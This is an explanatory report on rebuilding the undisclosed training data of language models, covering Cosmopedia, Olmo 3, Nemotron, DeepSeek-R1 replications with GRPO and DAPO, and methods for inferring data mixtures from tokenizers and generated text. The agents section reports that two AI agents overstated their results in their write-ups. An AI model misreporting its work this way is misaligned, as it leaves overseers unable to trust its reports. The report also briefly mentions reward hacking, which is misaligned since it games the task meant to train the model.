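Hugging Face tried to recreate Phi-1.5's synthetic training data with Cosmopedia, 25 billion tokens of textbooks, stories and articles written by the open-weight model Mixtral. To test the corpus, Hugging Face added 5 billion tokens, mostly from existing code and web sources, and trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model, Cosmo-1B, on six passes through the combined set. Cosmo-1B beat the public 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on four tests but fell short of Phi-1.5. Hugging Face suggests that the model that wrote the text, the range of topics or the prompts could explain the gap.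 The comparison can't separate these causes from each other or from the effect of architecture, because Cosmo-1B used Llama 2's architecture instead of Phi's.

Ai2's work on Olmo 3 suggests how much a published procedure can help. Ai2 made its own versions of three public datasets of rewritten mathematics and code because the originals' licences were too restrictive. For one mathematics dataset, it used a Qwen model to apply the published prompt to the same source pages. Adding the original had raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 16.0 points, and Ai2's version, which had more tokens, raised it by 18.5. For the other mathematics dataset, the gains were 7.0 points with the original and 8.0 with Ai2's version. The code dataset was less successful, as Ai2's version, with 5 billion tokens, raised the score on a programming test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. A team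 that has the published procedure may still need to experiment to get the same benefit.

### Does more disclosure lead to better results?

| Attempt | What the developer disclosed | Substitute data | Result against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | Named sources and shares | 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.1 points behind on HELM |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Named sources and shares | The same corpus | About level |
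| OpenWebText | Selection rule | 38 gigabytes | Similar on most text-prediction tests |
| OpenCLIP | Short account of the method | 400 million pairs | 0.3 to 2.7 points behind on ImageNet |
| MetaCLIP | Short account of the method | 400 million pairs | 2.5 points ahead on ImageNet |
| Cosmo-1B | General idea and number of topics | 25 billion synthetic tokens | Behind Phi-1.5 |

The least detailed description led to one of the two clear misses, but the most detailed one led to both a miss and a match. Working from the same short account of CLIP, one team fell slightly short of OpenAI and another did better. Six attempts are too few to show a trend, and teams whose models turned out badly may not have published them.

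Other differences could also explain these results. The RedPajama team had older chips than Geng and Liu. Meta's researchers started more than two years after OpenAI published CLIP, when people knew more about filtering image data, and they had a large company's resources. OpenCLIP closed most of its gap by using more data, so its result is weak evidence of how well anyone had described the original. The targets also varied in difficulty. Anyone can collect pages linked from Reddit, but Hugging Face had to guess how to prompt a model. A better test would give several teams the same budget and descriptions of the same corpus that vary in detail.

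MetaCLIP's success suggests that the kind of detail matters as much as the amount. Xu and colleagues used the limit per query to work out how to select data, whereas the RedPajama team knew Llama 1's sources but had to invent most of its own quality filters.

### Borrowing recipes from fully open models

Matching the size of a modern corpus has become harder. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models have grown about 3.1-fold a year since 2022. But practitioners no longer have to start from a one-paragraph description, because developers of fully open models have published tested recipes.

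The description of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is among the most complete. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Its basic filters removed about 85% of them, and three quarters of the rest were duplicates. Ai2 removed duplicates across all snapshots, a step that had hardly helped in Penedo and colleagues' experiments. It then reintroduced some repetition based on page quality. In one example from the report, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. Good pages tend to have more copies, so deduplication reduces their share of the corpus, and repeating them restores some of it.

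Ai2 also released the corpus, the code and the intermediate models. Even so, outsiders cannot trace all of the training data to its origin. By Ai2's labels, about 58% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture are synthetic. Some came from Qwen and Gemini models, whose training data are undisclosed.

Marin, a Stanford-led project, is useful for its detailed technical retrospectives on training runs, which Islam and Zaman accepted in place of a technical report. Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions, has a recipe for a much more multilingual corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 40% of them in languages other than English. Its developers also removed pages whose owners had since blocked AI crawlers.

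Other teams already borrow recipes in this way. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a Hebrew model, sampled NVIDIA's public web corpus in the proportions NVIDIA had used for the third phase of an earlier Nemotron model. For Soofi S, a German consortium went further and trained the unchanged architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on 26.7 trillion tokens with much more German (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, 2026). The consortium wanted to isolate the effect of the data by comparing two models with the same architecture, although this works only as far as the training settings also match. It plans to release exact token counts for every source, but some of the text is under commercial licences, so outsiders won't be able to download all of it.

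### How much of Nemotron's data is public

NVIDIA calls its Nemotron models open and has released several trillion tokens of training data. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it promised to release all the data it has the right to redistribute, which excludes any data it is allowed to train on but not share.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) divides the pretraining corpus into 15 categories and gives their shares in both phases of training. One category combines OpenWebText with Reddit data and an older public collection. For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, which trained on about 20 trillion tokens, NVIDIA writes in the model card that it discloses all the datasets and has released "major portions of the pre-training corpus", which could mean 60% or 95%. *Nemotron Training Recipes*, a secondary guide, adds that NVIDIA's documentation for Nano distinguishes the open data in its public recipe from the full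 data behind its published scores. Someone who runs the public recipe should not expect to match those scores exactly.

The released parts can still be valuable. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), they include 173 billion tokens of recent code from GitHub and a set of synthetic legal texts. In one test, adding the legal texts to Nano's pretraining raised the average score on a set of legal questions from 64.6 to 74.7. But some of the data come with conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026) used an NVIDIA dataset partly generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models, and notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on it must also follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

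### Data or computation?

The best fully open models now score close to open-weight models of the same size. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, the finished model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B averages 75.9 across 16 benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B averages 75.1, and Qwen 3 VL 32B, which also handles images, averages 77.8. Olmo's small lead over Qwen 3 32B depends on its 31-point lead on one instruction-following test, which was developed by Ai2, the maker of Olmo. Without that test, Qwen 3 32B leads by about a point. Qwen 3 32B's largest advantage over Olmo is on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it scores 67.3 and Olmo scores 57.5.

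Ai2 trained Olmo on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B. The two models have nearly the same number of parameters, so training Qwen took about six times as much computation. With the constants from the original Chinchilla study, the scaling law above predicts that the extra tokens alone would lower the loss by about 0.04. Yandex saw gains of several points on a knowledge test from smaller reductions in loss, so extra training could plausibly account for much of Qwen's lead on science questions. This estimate is rough because the constants come from other data and much shorter runs.

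Base models provide better evidence because several are similar in size but were trained on different data. Alibaba did not release the base model of Qwen 3 32B, so this comparison uses Qwen 2.5. The scores come from Ai2, and the compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Base model | Tokens (trillions) | Operations (10²⁴) | Mathematics | Code | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
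| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 1.2 | 53.9 | 20.5 | 75.3 |
| Marin 32B | 6.4 | 1.2 | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.7 | 1.1 | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 | 6.3 | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18 | 3.5 | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 |

Ai2 kept most of OLMo 2's design and settings for Olmo 3 and used about as much computation, but built new datasets for every stage. The new data therefore probably explain most of the gain in the code score, which nearly doubled. The score on science and medicine hardly changed. All three fully open 32-billion-parameter models score between 74 and 76 on those subjects, about seven points below Qwen 2.5, which was trained with three times as much computation.

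But more computation alone does not guarantee higher scores. Apertus used nearly twice as much computation as Qwen 2.5 and scored lower in all three areas, partly because its developers spent much of it on other languages and excluded more text. Soofi S also beat Olmo 3 32B on Droste and colleagues' English tests with about half the computation, although the two models' architectures also differ.

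In code and mathematics, better public data have closed much of the gap. In science and medicine, the remaining gap could come from Qwen's longer training, better text, or test questions in its training data, and nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much each contributed. The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 often matched or beat Qwen 2.5 with less computation. On Ai2's newer coding tests, however, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gets less than half of Qwen's score.

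### Which kind of reproduction each attempt achieved

None of the six earlier attempts was an exact reproduction, because no team had the original data. None demonstrated behavioural reproduction either. OpenCLIP's strengths in image classification and retrieval differed from CLIP's, which suggests that the two models did not behave alike on every task.

OpenLLaMA reproduced the scores of Llama 7B, and Gokaslan and Cohen approximately reproduced those of GPT-2. OpenCLIP matched the small version of CLIP on ImageNet but needed almost six times as many image-text pairs to come close to the larger one. MetaCLIP outperformed the original CLIP. It also reproduced the finding that OpenAI's way of balancing the data helps, by running an experiment without the limit.

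RedPajama-INCITE and Cosmo-1B fell short of their target scores. Cosmo-1B only weakly supports Microsoft's finding that a small model can learn a lot from synthetic textbooks, because Hugging Face compared it with models that differed in more than their data. Ai2's tests of its rewritten mathematics data give stronger evidence for a related finding, that training on rewritten web pages improves mathematics scores. Ai2 reproduced this result using a different model to do the rewriting.

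## Replicating DeepSeek-R1 without its data

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so outsiders have a better chance of reproducing it. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, whose weights DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a report that outlined the method. Within a few months, about twenty projects had tried to give other models similar reasoning ability. Some trained a model on R1's answers, while others tried to repeat the reinforcement learning.

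### What DeepSeek published

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, both built on the V3 base model. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. It used a fixed template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. Simple rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right markers. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics contest with 30 questions, the average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

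To make R1 itself, DeepSeek went through four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long worked answers.
2. It applied reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, as with R1-Zero.
3. It sampled new answers from the resulting model, kept the good ones, added V3's examples on subjects such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model again on the combined set.
4. It applied reinforcement learning once more, with prompts of every kind.

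DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output and released those too.

DeepSeek did not release the prompts, the example answers or the training code. Its report gives the formula for the reinforcement-learning algorithm but no values for the algorithm's two main settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of replications, points out that the report also omits the training settings for the small models. Even checking the published scores took some guesswork, because DeepSeek averaged between 4 and 64 answers per question but didn't say how many it used for each test, according to *Open R1* (Hugging Face, 2025), the repository of one replication project. When Hugging Face ran the released models, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 on AIME, compared with the 72.6 DeepSeek reported, and the 70-billion-parameter model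 scored 63.0, compared with 70.0.

In September 2025 the journal Nature published a revised version. The reviewers had prompted DeepSeek to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it used, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall, works at Hugging Face. The supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has sections on the data, the training settings, the cost and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. DeepSeek added the same material to its own report, including these figures:

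| Domain | Reinforcement-learning prompts | How DeepSeek graded the answers | Fine-tuning examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 17,000 | Hidden tests | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check | 10,395 | 2,739 |
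| General | 66,000 | Two models trained on ranked answers | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The accompanying text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems and 12,000 questions about harmful requests, and it isn't clear whether the table's counts include them. DeepSeek describes how it made some of the graders. For 7,655 programming problems whose official tests were not public, it had an older model write candidate tests, then kept only the tests that accepted correct programs and caught faulty ones.

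The revised report also gives R1's scores after each stage of training. On AIME, it scored 59.0 after the first fine-tuning, 74.0 after the first round of reinforcement learning, 78.1 after the second fine-tuning and 79.8 at the end. A team that rebuilt the whole process could use these scores to find the stage where it fell behind. With the table, it could also assemble a substitute dataset of the right size and balance, although it would still have to find its own questions. But most replications date from spring 2025, when outsiders had only the January report.

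### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO removes the need for this second network by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the answers with one another.

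If the answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Had three of the four been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one.

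To keep each update small, GRPO compares the probability the model now gives an answer with the probability it gave when it wrote it. If ρᵢ is the ratio of the new probability to the old, the training program maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D.

The clip function holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the right answer's probability by more than 20%, or lowering a wrong answer's by more than 20%, brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. ε and β are the two settings for which the January formula has no values.

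Choosing GRPO over PPO may not affect scores much. In DeepSeek's test on a mathematics task, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. Several of the replications that Zhang and colleagues list used PPO.

### Training on R1's answers

Hugging Face planned its Open-R1 project in three steps. It would first reproduce DeepSeek's small models by training on R1's answers, then reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally take a base model through all the training stages.

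For the first step, Hugging Face collected 350,000 reasoning traces from R1, which are answers with the reasoning written out, in mathematics, code and science. It kept only answers that it could verify. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek had started from, on eight chips. Because DeepSeek had not published its settings, Hugging Face ran ten experiments to test choices such as the learning rate and whether to include science. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* compares the result with DeepSeek's model. The last column adds DeepSeek's published scores for its own model.

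| Test | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model, tested by Hugging Face | DeepSeek's model, as DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 (contest problems) | 89.0 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

In another set of runs, Hugging Face got 50.8, 94.5, 50.5 and 37.4 for DeepSeek's model, so repeating the tests can move a score by up to two points. Only the 4.5-point gap on MATH-500 is clearly larger than that. The replication therefore reproduced DeepSeek's scores well on three of the four tests, using fewer than half as many examples as DeepSeek.

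The replication depended on R1 itself, though, which wrote every reasoning trace in the training set. OpenFold and LAION also used the original models, AlphaFold 2 and CLIP, but only to make part of their substitute data. Outsiders could use R1 this way because its weights were open and it displays its reasoning. The result reveals little about how R1 learned to reason, which was the subject of the second and third steps. Hugging Face announced the first step as complete on 26 May 2025, and its repository lists no such announcement for the other two. The repository does include a program for GRPO, so outsiders can attempt the second step.

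Other groups took the same route with larger models. The table uses figures that Zhang and colleagues collected for 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. "Instruct" means Alibaba had already post-trained the model to follow instructions.

| Project | Training examples | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | Base | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | Base | 72.7 |
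| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | Instruct | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Instruct | 68.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | Instruct | 63.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | Instruct | 57.1 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | Instruct | 56.7 |

Two projects matched DeepSeek. Light-R1 did so with a tenth of the examples, partly by choosing problems that a weaker model usually got wrong, but it also had an advantage because it started from an Instruct model. The scores for LIMO and s1K-1.1 are more surprising, because a thousand examples cannot teach much mathematics. The Qwen model must already have learned most of what it needed.

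### Repeating the reinforcement learning

DeepSeek had also applied R1-Zero's method directly to Qwen2.5-32B, which then scored 47 on AIME. The same model scored far higher, 72.6, when trained on R1's answers, but the lower result gave outsiders a target that didn't require a model as large as V3.

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to match that result in *DAPO* (2025). The team started from the same Qwen model and collected 17,000 problems from the web and official competition pages. To make grading reliable, they used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new question was a + b + c. With the published algorithm, the model scored only 30. The team then made five cumulative changes.

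| Change | What it does | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | GRPO as published | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Higher upper clip | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Soft length penalty | Takes off more reward as an answer nears the limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token the same weight | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions that the model gets all right or all wrong | 50 |

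The two changes for long answers address a flaw in the default reward, which penalized any answer that ran past the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. The team first left such answers out of training, then introduced a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows until the limit of 20,480.

The clipping problem arises because the clip limits each token's ratio ρ. With ε at 0.2, the clip lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012. A token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, so the clip doesn't restrict its rise, since a probability can't exceed 1. Likely words therefore became likelier while unusual ones stayed rare, and the model began to give nearly identical answers to the same question. The team raised the upper ε to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2.

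Token-level loss gives every token equal weight. GRPO instead averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. If one answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the weight, so the model learns too little from good long answers and isn't penalized enough for rambling.

Dynamic sampling produced the largest gain. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens more often as the model improves, so the team kept drawing questions until it could fill each batch only with those that had both right and wrong answers.

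The final score of 50 beat DeepSeek's 47 in half as many training steps. The saving in computation was probably smaller, because dynamic sampling generates answers that the program then discards. The three-point lead is only about one AIME question, but the improvement from 30 to 50 is about six, although the gain from each change may depend on the order in which the team made them.

All five changes concern the algorithm or the reward, so missing prompts didn't cause the 17-point gap. Public contest problems were good enough once the training worked. In Yandex's pretraining experiments, by contrast, better data mattered most.

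The revised version of DeepSeek's January report supports the suspicion in *DAPO* that the original left out critical details. The revised list of contributions credits Zhibin Gou with a "large PPO clipping strategy" that improved GRPO and with helping to show that the strategy mattered. DeepSeek had apparently met a similar problem with the clip and solved it. The revised report also explains that DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference copy with the latest model, since long training moves a model far from where it began. *DAPO* dealt with this drift by dropping the penalty altogether.

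The team released its code and prompts, so others can start from a working recipe. *AgentMath* (2025), a later project on mathematical reasoning with tools, used the higher clip and also removed the penalty.

### How much the replications owe to Qwen

Both routes started from pretrained models, usually a version of Qwen. Zhang and colleagues list eight projects that fine-tuned a model on reasoning traces, all starting from a version of Qwen2.5, and 15 that used reinforcement learning. Of those 15, ten started directly from Qwen2.5, four from Qwen models already trained on R1's answers, and one, Xiaomi's MiMo, from the company's own base model. None of the 15 started from DeepSeek-V3's base model, presumably because reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion parameters would have cost too much.

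The replications therefore replaced DeepSeek's undisclosed post-training data but relied on Alibaba's undisclosed pretraining data.

This matters because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces at least sometimes. If none of a group's answers is right, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek says that V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including a significant volume of worked reasoning, and that this allowed the base model to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The same is probably true of Qwen, but outsiders can't check how much worked reasoning its corpus contains.

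Qwen's data may also have included some of the test questions. The four 32-billion-parameter replications with scores for both years scored 7 to 19 points lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although the later exam may have been harder for them. The substitute data may also contain test questions. Zhang and colleagues found that few projects described removing test questions from their fine-tuning examples, and Light-R1's developers found parts of MATH-500 in several public datasets.

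These results are good evidence that R1's post-training method works on a second family of base models, but much weaker evidence that it would work on any base model. Applying one recipe, such as *DAPO*'s, to several base models with known training data would test the broader claim. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think shows that a strong reasoning model doesn't need Qwen's weights, although Qwen models generated some of its mid-training text.

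### Whether AI agents can fill the gaps

Much of the *DAPO* team's work was running experiments, finding faults and changing code. AI agents now do a lot of this kind of work, so a team that has a report but no data might hand the job to them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the method before. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that knew of the method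 from their training did better, but still did not fully solve the task.

Someone replicating R1 only needs to get GRPO working, since the method is already published. The evidence on whether agents can do this is more encouraging, but mostly indirect. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that many evaluations over the past year have found that agents make progress when success is easy to verify. In its two case studies, agents spent six days on the central questions of unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help, but their research was weak, and the papers' own researchers rejected the results. Such findings also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that public models were getting better at work relevant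 to AI research and that this was becoming harder to measure.

Reproducing DeepSeek's score of 47 on AIME suits agents because it is a clear numerical target. The fixes are also public now, so an agent could look them up, whereas the *DAPO* team had to find out why its model's answers had become so alike. However, even with knowledge of a published method, the newer models in Epoch AI's test fell short of its full gain. They were not given the paper, so the test probably understates what an agent could do with a detailed report. A direct test would give an agent the January 2025 report, the Qwen base model and a fixed computing budget, withhold the later fixes, and measure how far past 30 it got.

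Agents could also write substitute prompts and graders for the parts of R1's training outside mathematics and code, but they would have no such target there. DeepSeek graded its 66,000 general prompts with two private models trained on ranked answers, and an agent that built replacements could not check whether its models ranked answers the same way as DeepSeek's.

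## Inferring undisclosed data and compute from a released model

A team that has to build substitute data would benefit from knowing roughly what the original contained. The hidden data shaped the model's tokenizer, its weights and any text it generates, and researchers have found ways to infer what was in the data from each of these. Some methods recover the share of each language in a corpus to within a fraction of a percentage point, but those that test whether a particular text was included often do little better than guessing.

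### The order of a tokenizer's merges

Most developers build tokenizers with a pair-joining method called byte-pair encoding. Suppose a toy corpus contains "the" five times, "then" twice and "hen" four times. At first every letter is a separate token. The pair h-e occurs 11 times, t-h seven times and e-n six times, so the program joins h and e. In the next count, t-he occurs seven times and he-n six times, so it joins t and he into "the". That leaves four cases of he-n and two of the-n, so the program adds "hen" and finally "then".

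The finished tokenizer lists "he", "the", "hen", "then" without their counts, but the order still carries information about the corpus. If "hen" had been more common than "the", it would have come before "the" in the list.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked out how to turn such a list into an estimate of the data mixture. Imagine a tokenizer whose training text was part English prose and part program code, in unknown proportions. An outsider collects samples of both and counts pairs of characters. Per thousand pairs, the prose has 30 cases of t-h and 2 of a double space, while the code has 10 and 50. If the tokenizer's first merge was the double space, that pair must have been at least as common as t-h in the hidden text. With a code share of α,

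50α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 10α + 30(1 − α),

so α is at least 41%. Say the next merge was t-h, ahead of a semicolon followed by a new line, which occurs 25 times per thousand in the code and never in the prose. Then 10α + 30(1 − α) ≥ 25α, and α is at most 67%. Two merges have already narrowed the code share to between 41% and 67%.

With n categories, the merge m at each step gives the constraint

Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every other pair p,

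where αᵢ is the share of category i and cᵢ(m) is how often the pair m occurs in the sample of that category after all the earlier merges. A real tokenizer yields billions of these inequalities. Some of them conflict, because the samples are not the text that the developer used. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and look for the shares that make the total violation as small as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem with efficient solvers. Theirs starts with a few inequalities, finds a solution, adds the inequalities that the solution breaks, and repeats. The hardest cases take up to a day on ordinary processors.

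To measure accuracy, the team trained 100 tokenizers for each main setting on random mixtures whose proportions it knew. The table converts the results into the typical error in a category's share.

| Test | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 0.015 |
| 112 natural languages | 0.014 |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 |
| Web, books, Wikipedia, academic text and code | 1.3 |
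| 10 natural languages, tokenizer built from characters instead of bytes | 0.9 |
| 10 natural languages, with samples from Wikipedia instead of the web | 1.7 |

Languages are easy to separate because they have different words, while English books and web pages share most of theirs. The last row is probably the best guide to real use because an outsider never has samples from exactly the developer's collection. In this test, that mismatch made the error about a hundred times larger. An estimate with an error of 1.7 points is still useful for a language that makes up 20% of a corpus, but not for one that makes up 1%.

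Many companies with closed models publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs, and Hayase and colleagues applied the method to those too. They estimated that the text used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was 99% English, and that code made up 63% of the text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 58% for an early Claude tokenizer. Languages other than English made up an estimated 39% for GPT-4o, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5. The estimated share of books was surprisingly large for every tokenizer they examined, between 7% and 26%. It was 15% for GPT-2, although OpenAI had collected only web pages linked from Reddit. OpenAI did find some books among those pages, but the method is also least accurate for categories of English text, so it may overestimate books.

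### When the tokenizer's text is not the model's text

All these figures describe the text on which the developer trained the tokenizer. The developer may train the model on a different mixture, as Meta apparently did with Llama 1. The inferred languages match Meta's description well, with no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi, but the inferred sources don't. Meta reported that Common Crawl and C4 made up 82% of the pretraining data and books 4.5%, whereas the tokenizer's merges imply 11% web text and 23% books. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer mainly on books because books use more standard vocabulary.

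For Llama 3, Meta took the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. The added merges imply that they were learned from text that was 48% non-English, but Meta reported that multilingual text made up 8% of Llama 3.1's training data. Treating the tokenizer estimate as the training mixture would therefore overstate the non-English share by a factor of six. The estimate is so high because GPT-3.5's tokenizer already handled English well and Meta needed extra tokens for other languages.

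Some developers reuse an existing tokenizer. Ai2's first OLMo model, Pythia and the DataComp-LM models all use GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, which was trained on the Pile, a public corpus. Its merges contain no information about OLMo's own corpus. Trinity Large's tokenizer predates the multilingual part of the model's corpus. Inferring training data from a tokenizer is safest when the developer trained the tokenizer for that model, but even then it shows what the developer was preparing for more than what the model finally learned from.

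In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Alibaba tried to recover finer detail by estimating how often each token occurs in the hidden text (*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*). Byte-pair encoding numbers its tokens in order of creation, so common tokens tend to have low numbers. On logarithmic scales, frequency falls roughly in a straight line as the number rises, and the team found that this pattern looks much the same for different languages and kinds of text. Their method plots the tokens of a corpus whose token frequencies are known and fits up to 14 lines through the points, some through the middle of the cloud and others nearer its edges. Each line gives a candidate frequency for a token in the target tokenizer. The estimate is a weighted average of these candidates, with more weight on those that have many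 known tokens nearby.

In controlled tests, the average error was as low as 3.0% of the true value for tokens and 3.1% for categories. With all 14 lines and a known corpus that mixed several sources, the token error was about 3.6% for languages and 4.5% for kinds of text, but using a badly chosen single source raised it to 9%. In the most realistic test, on SmolLM, a small Hugging Face model with a public corpus, the error was about 5.7% for tokens and 6% for categories, compared with 9% for Hayase and colleagues' method.

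The older method's results in that comparison are compatible with those from its own tests, though they look much worse. Zhang, Ren and colleagues found that, for four equally common languages, its estimates were off by 9% of each share, or about 2.3 percentage points. That is close to the 1.7-point error in the Wikipedia test, and both tests used samples from a different collection than the tokenizer's training text.

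The new method estimates a token's frequency only from its number, so two neighbours in the list get nearly the same estimate even if one is much rarer. The error for a particular word may therefore exceed 3%. The team also could not directly test its results for the tokenizers that matter most, because their training corpora are hidden. The paper lists Qwen among these, although several members of the team work on Alibaba's Qwen models.

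### Classifying the text a model generates

A base model learns to produce text like its training data. If 10% of the corpus was code, roughly 10% of the text it generates without a prompt should be code. An outsider can therefore estimate the mix of the training data by generating a few thousand passages this way and counting how many resemble each type of source.

The method needs a classifier that can recognise the sources, and such classifiers are surprisingly accurate. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small one to distinguish three public corpora that all come from Common Crawl and went through similar filters. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only two of the corpora, C4 and FineWeb, it was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers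 averaged 63%. Formatting explains part of this. Accuracy fell from 87% to 72% after line breaks, lists and similar marks were removed, which leaves differences in vocabulary and subject to explain the rest.

These traces carry over into the text a model generates. Mansour and Heckel had three models, each trained on a different web corpus, generate text from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora assigned 89.2% of the generated passages to the right corpus, almost the same as its 89.8% accuracy on real text.

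Mansour and Heckel then tested whether the method could recover a mixture, using two models with 1.3 billion parameters and known training mixtures. The developers of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of the RedPajama corpus, had released both. One was trained on Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia, and the other on those four plus C4, arXiv and Stack Exchange. Mansour and Heckel generated 2,048 passages from each model. The estimated shares were close to the true ones for most sources, although the paper plots them without giving an overall error. For the four-source model, they also tried letting the classifier choose among all seven sources. It correctly assigned almost no passages to arXiv or Stack Exchange, but wrongly assigned some to C4, which is itself an extract of Common Crawl.

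With 2,048 passages, chance alone shifts a 4% share by only about 0.4 points. Confusion between similar sources does more damage. If a corpus is 80% Common Crawl and 20% C4, and the classifier mistakes each for the other 15% of the time, it will report C4's share as

0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 29%.

Someone who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this, as long as those rates are the same on generated text as on real text. The correction can't account for a source that was left out of the classifier's categories, because the classifier has to assign every passage to one of them. It would presumably divide licensed news articles or private chat logs among the public sources that resemble them.

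The method also works best on base models. A chat model given a single random token tends to reply with a greeting, so Mansour and Heckel compared chat models by giving them the same prompts and training classifiers to tell their answers apart. Most pairs were easy to separate, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were hard to separate on prompts from OpenHermes, a public fine-tuning dataset. A small classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time on those prompts, and a much stronger one was wrong 30% of the time. The same pair was much easier to separate on prompts from two other datasets.

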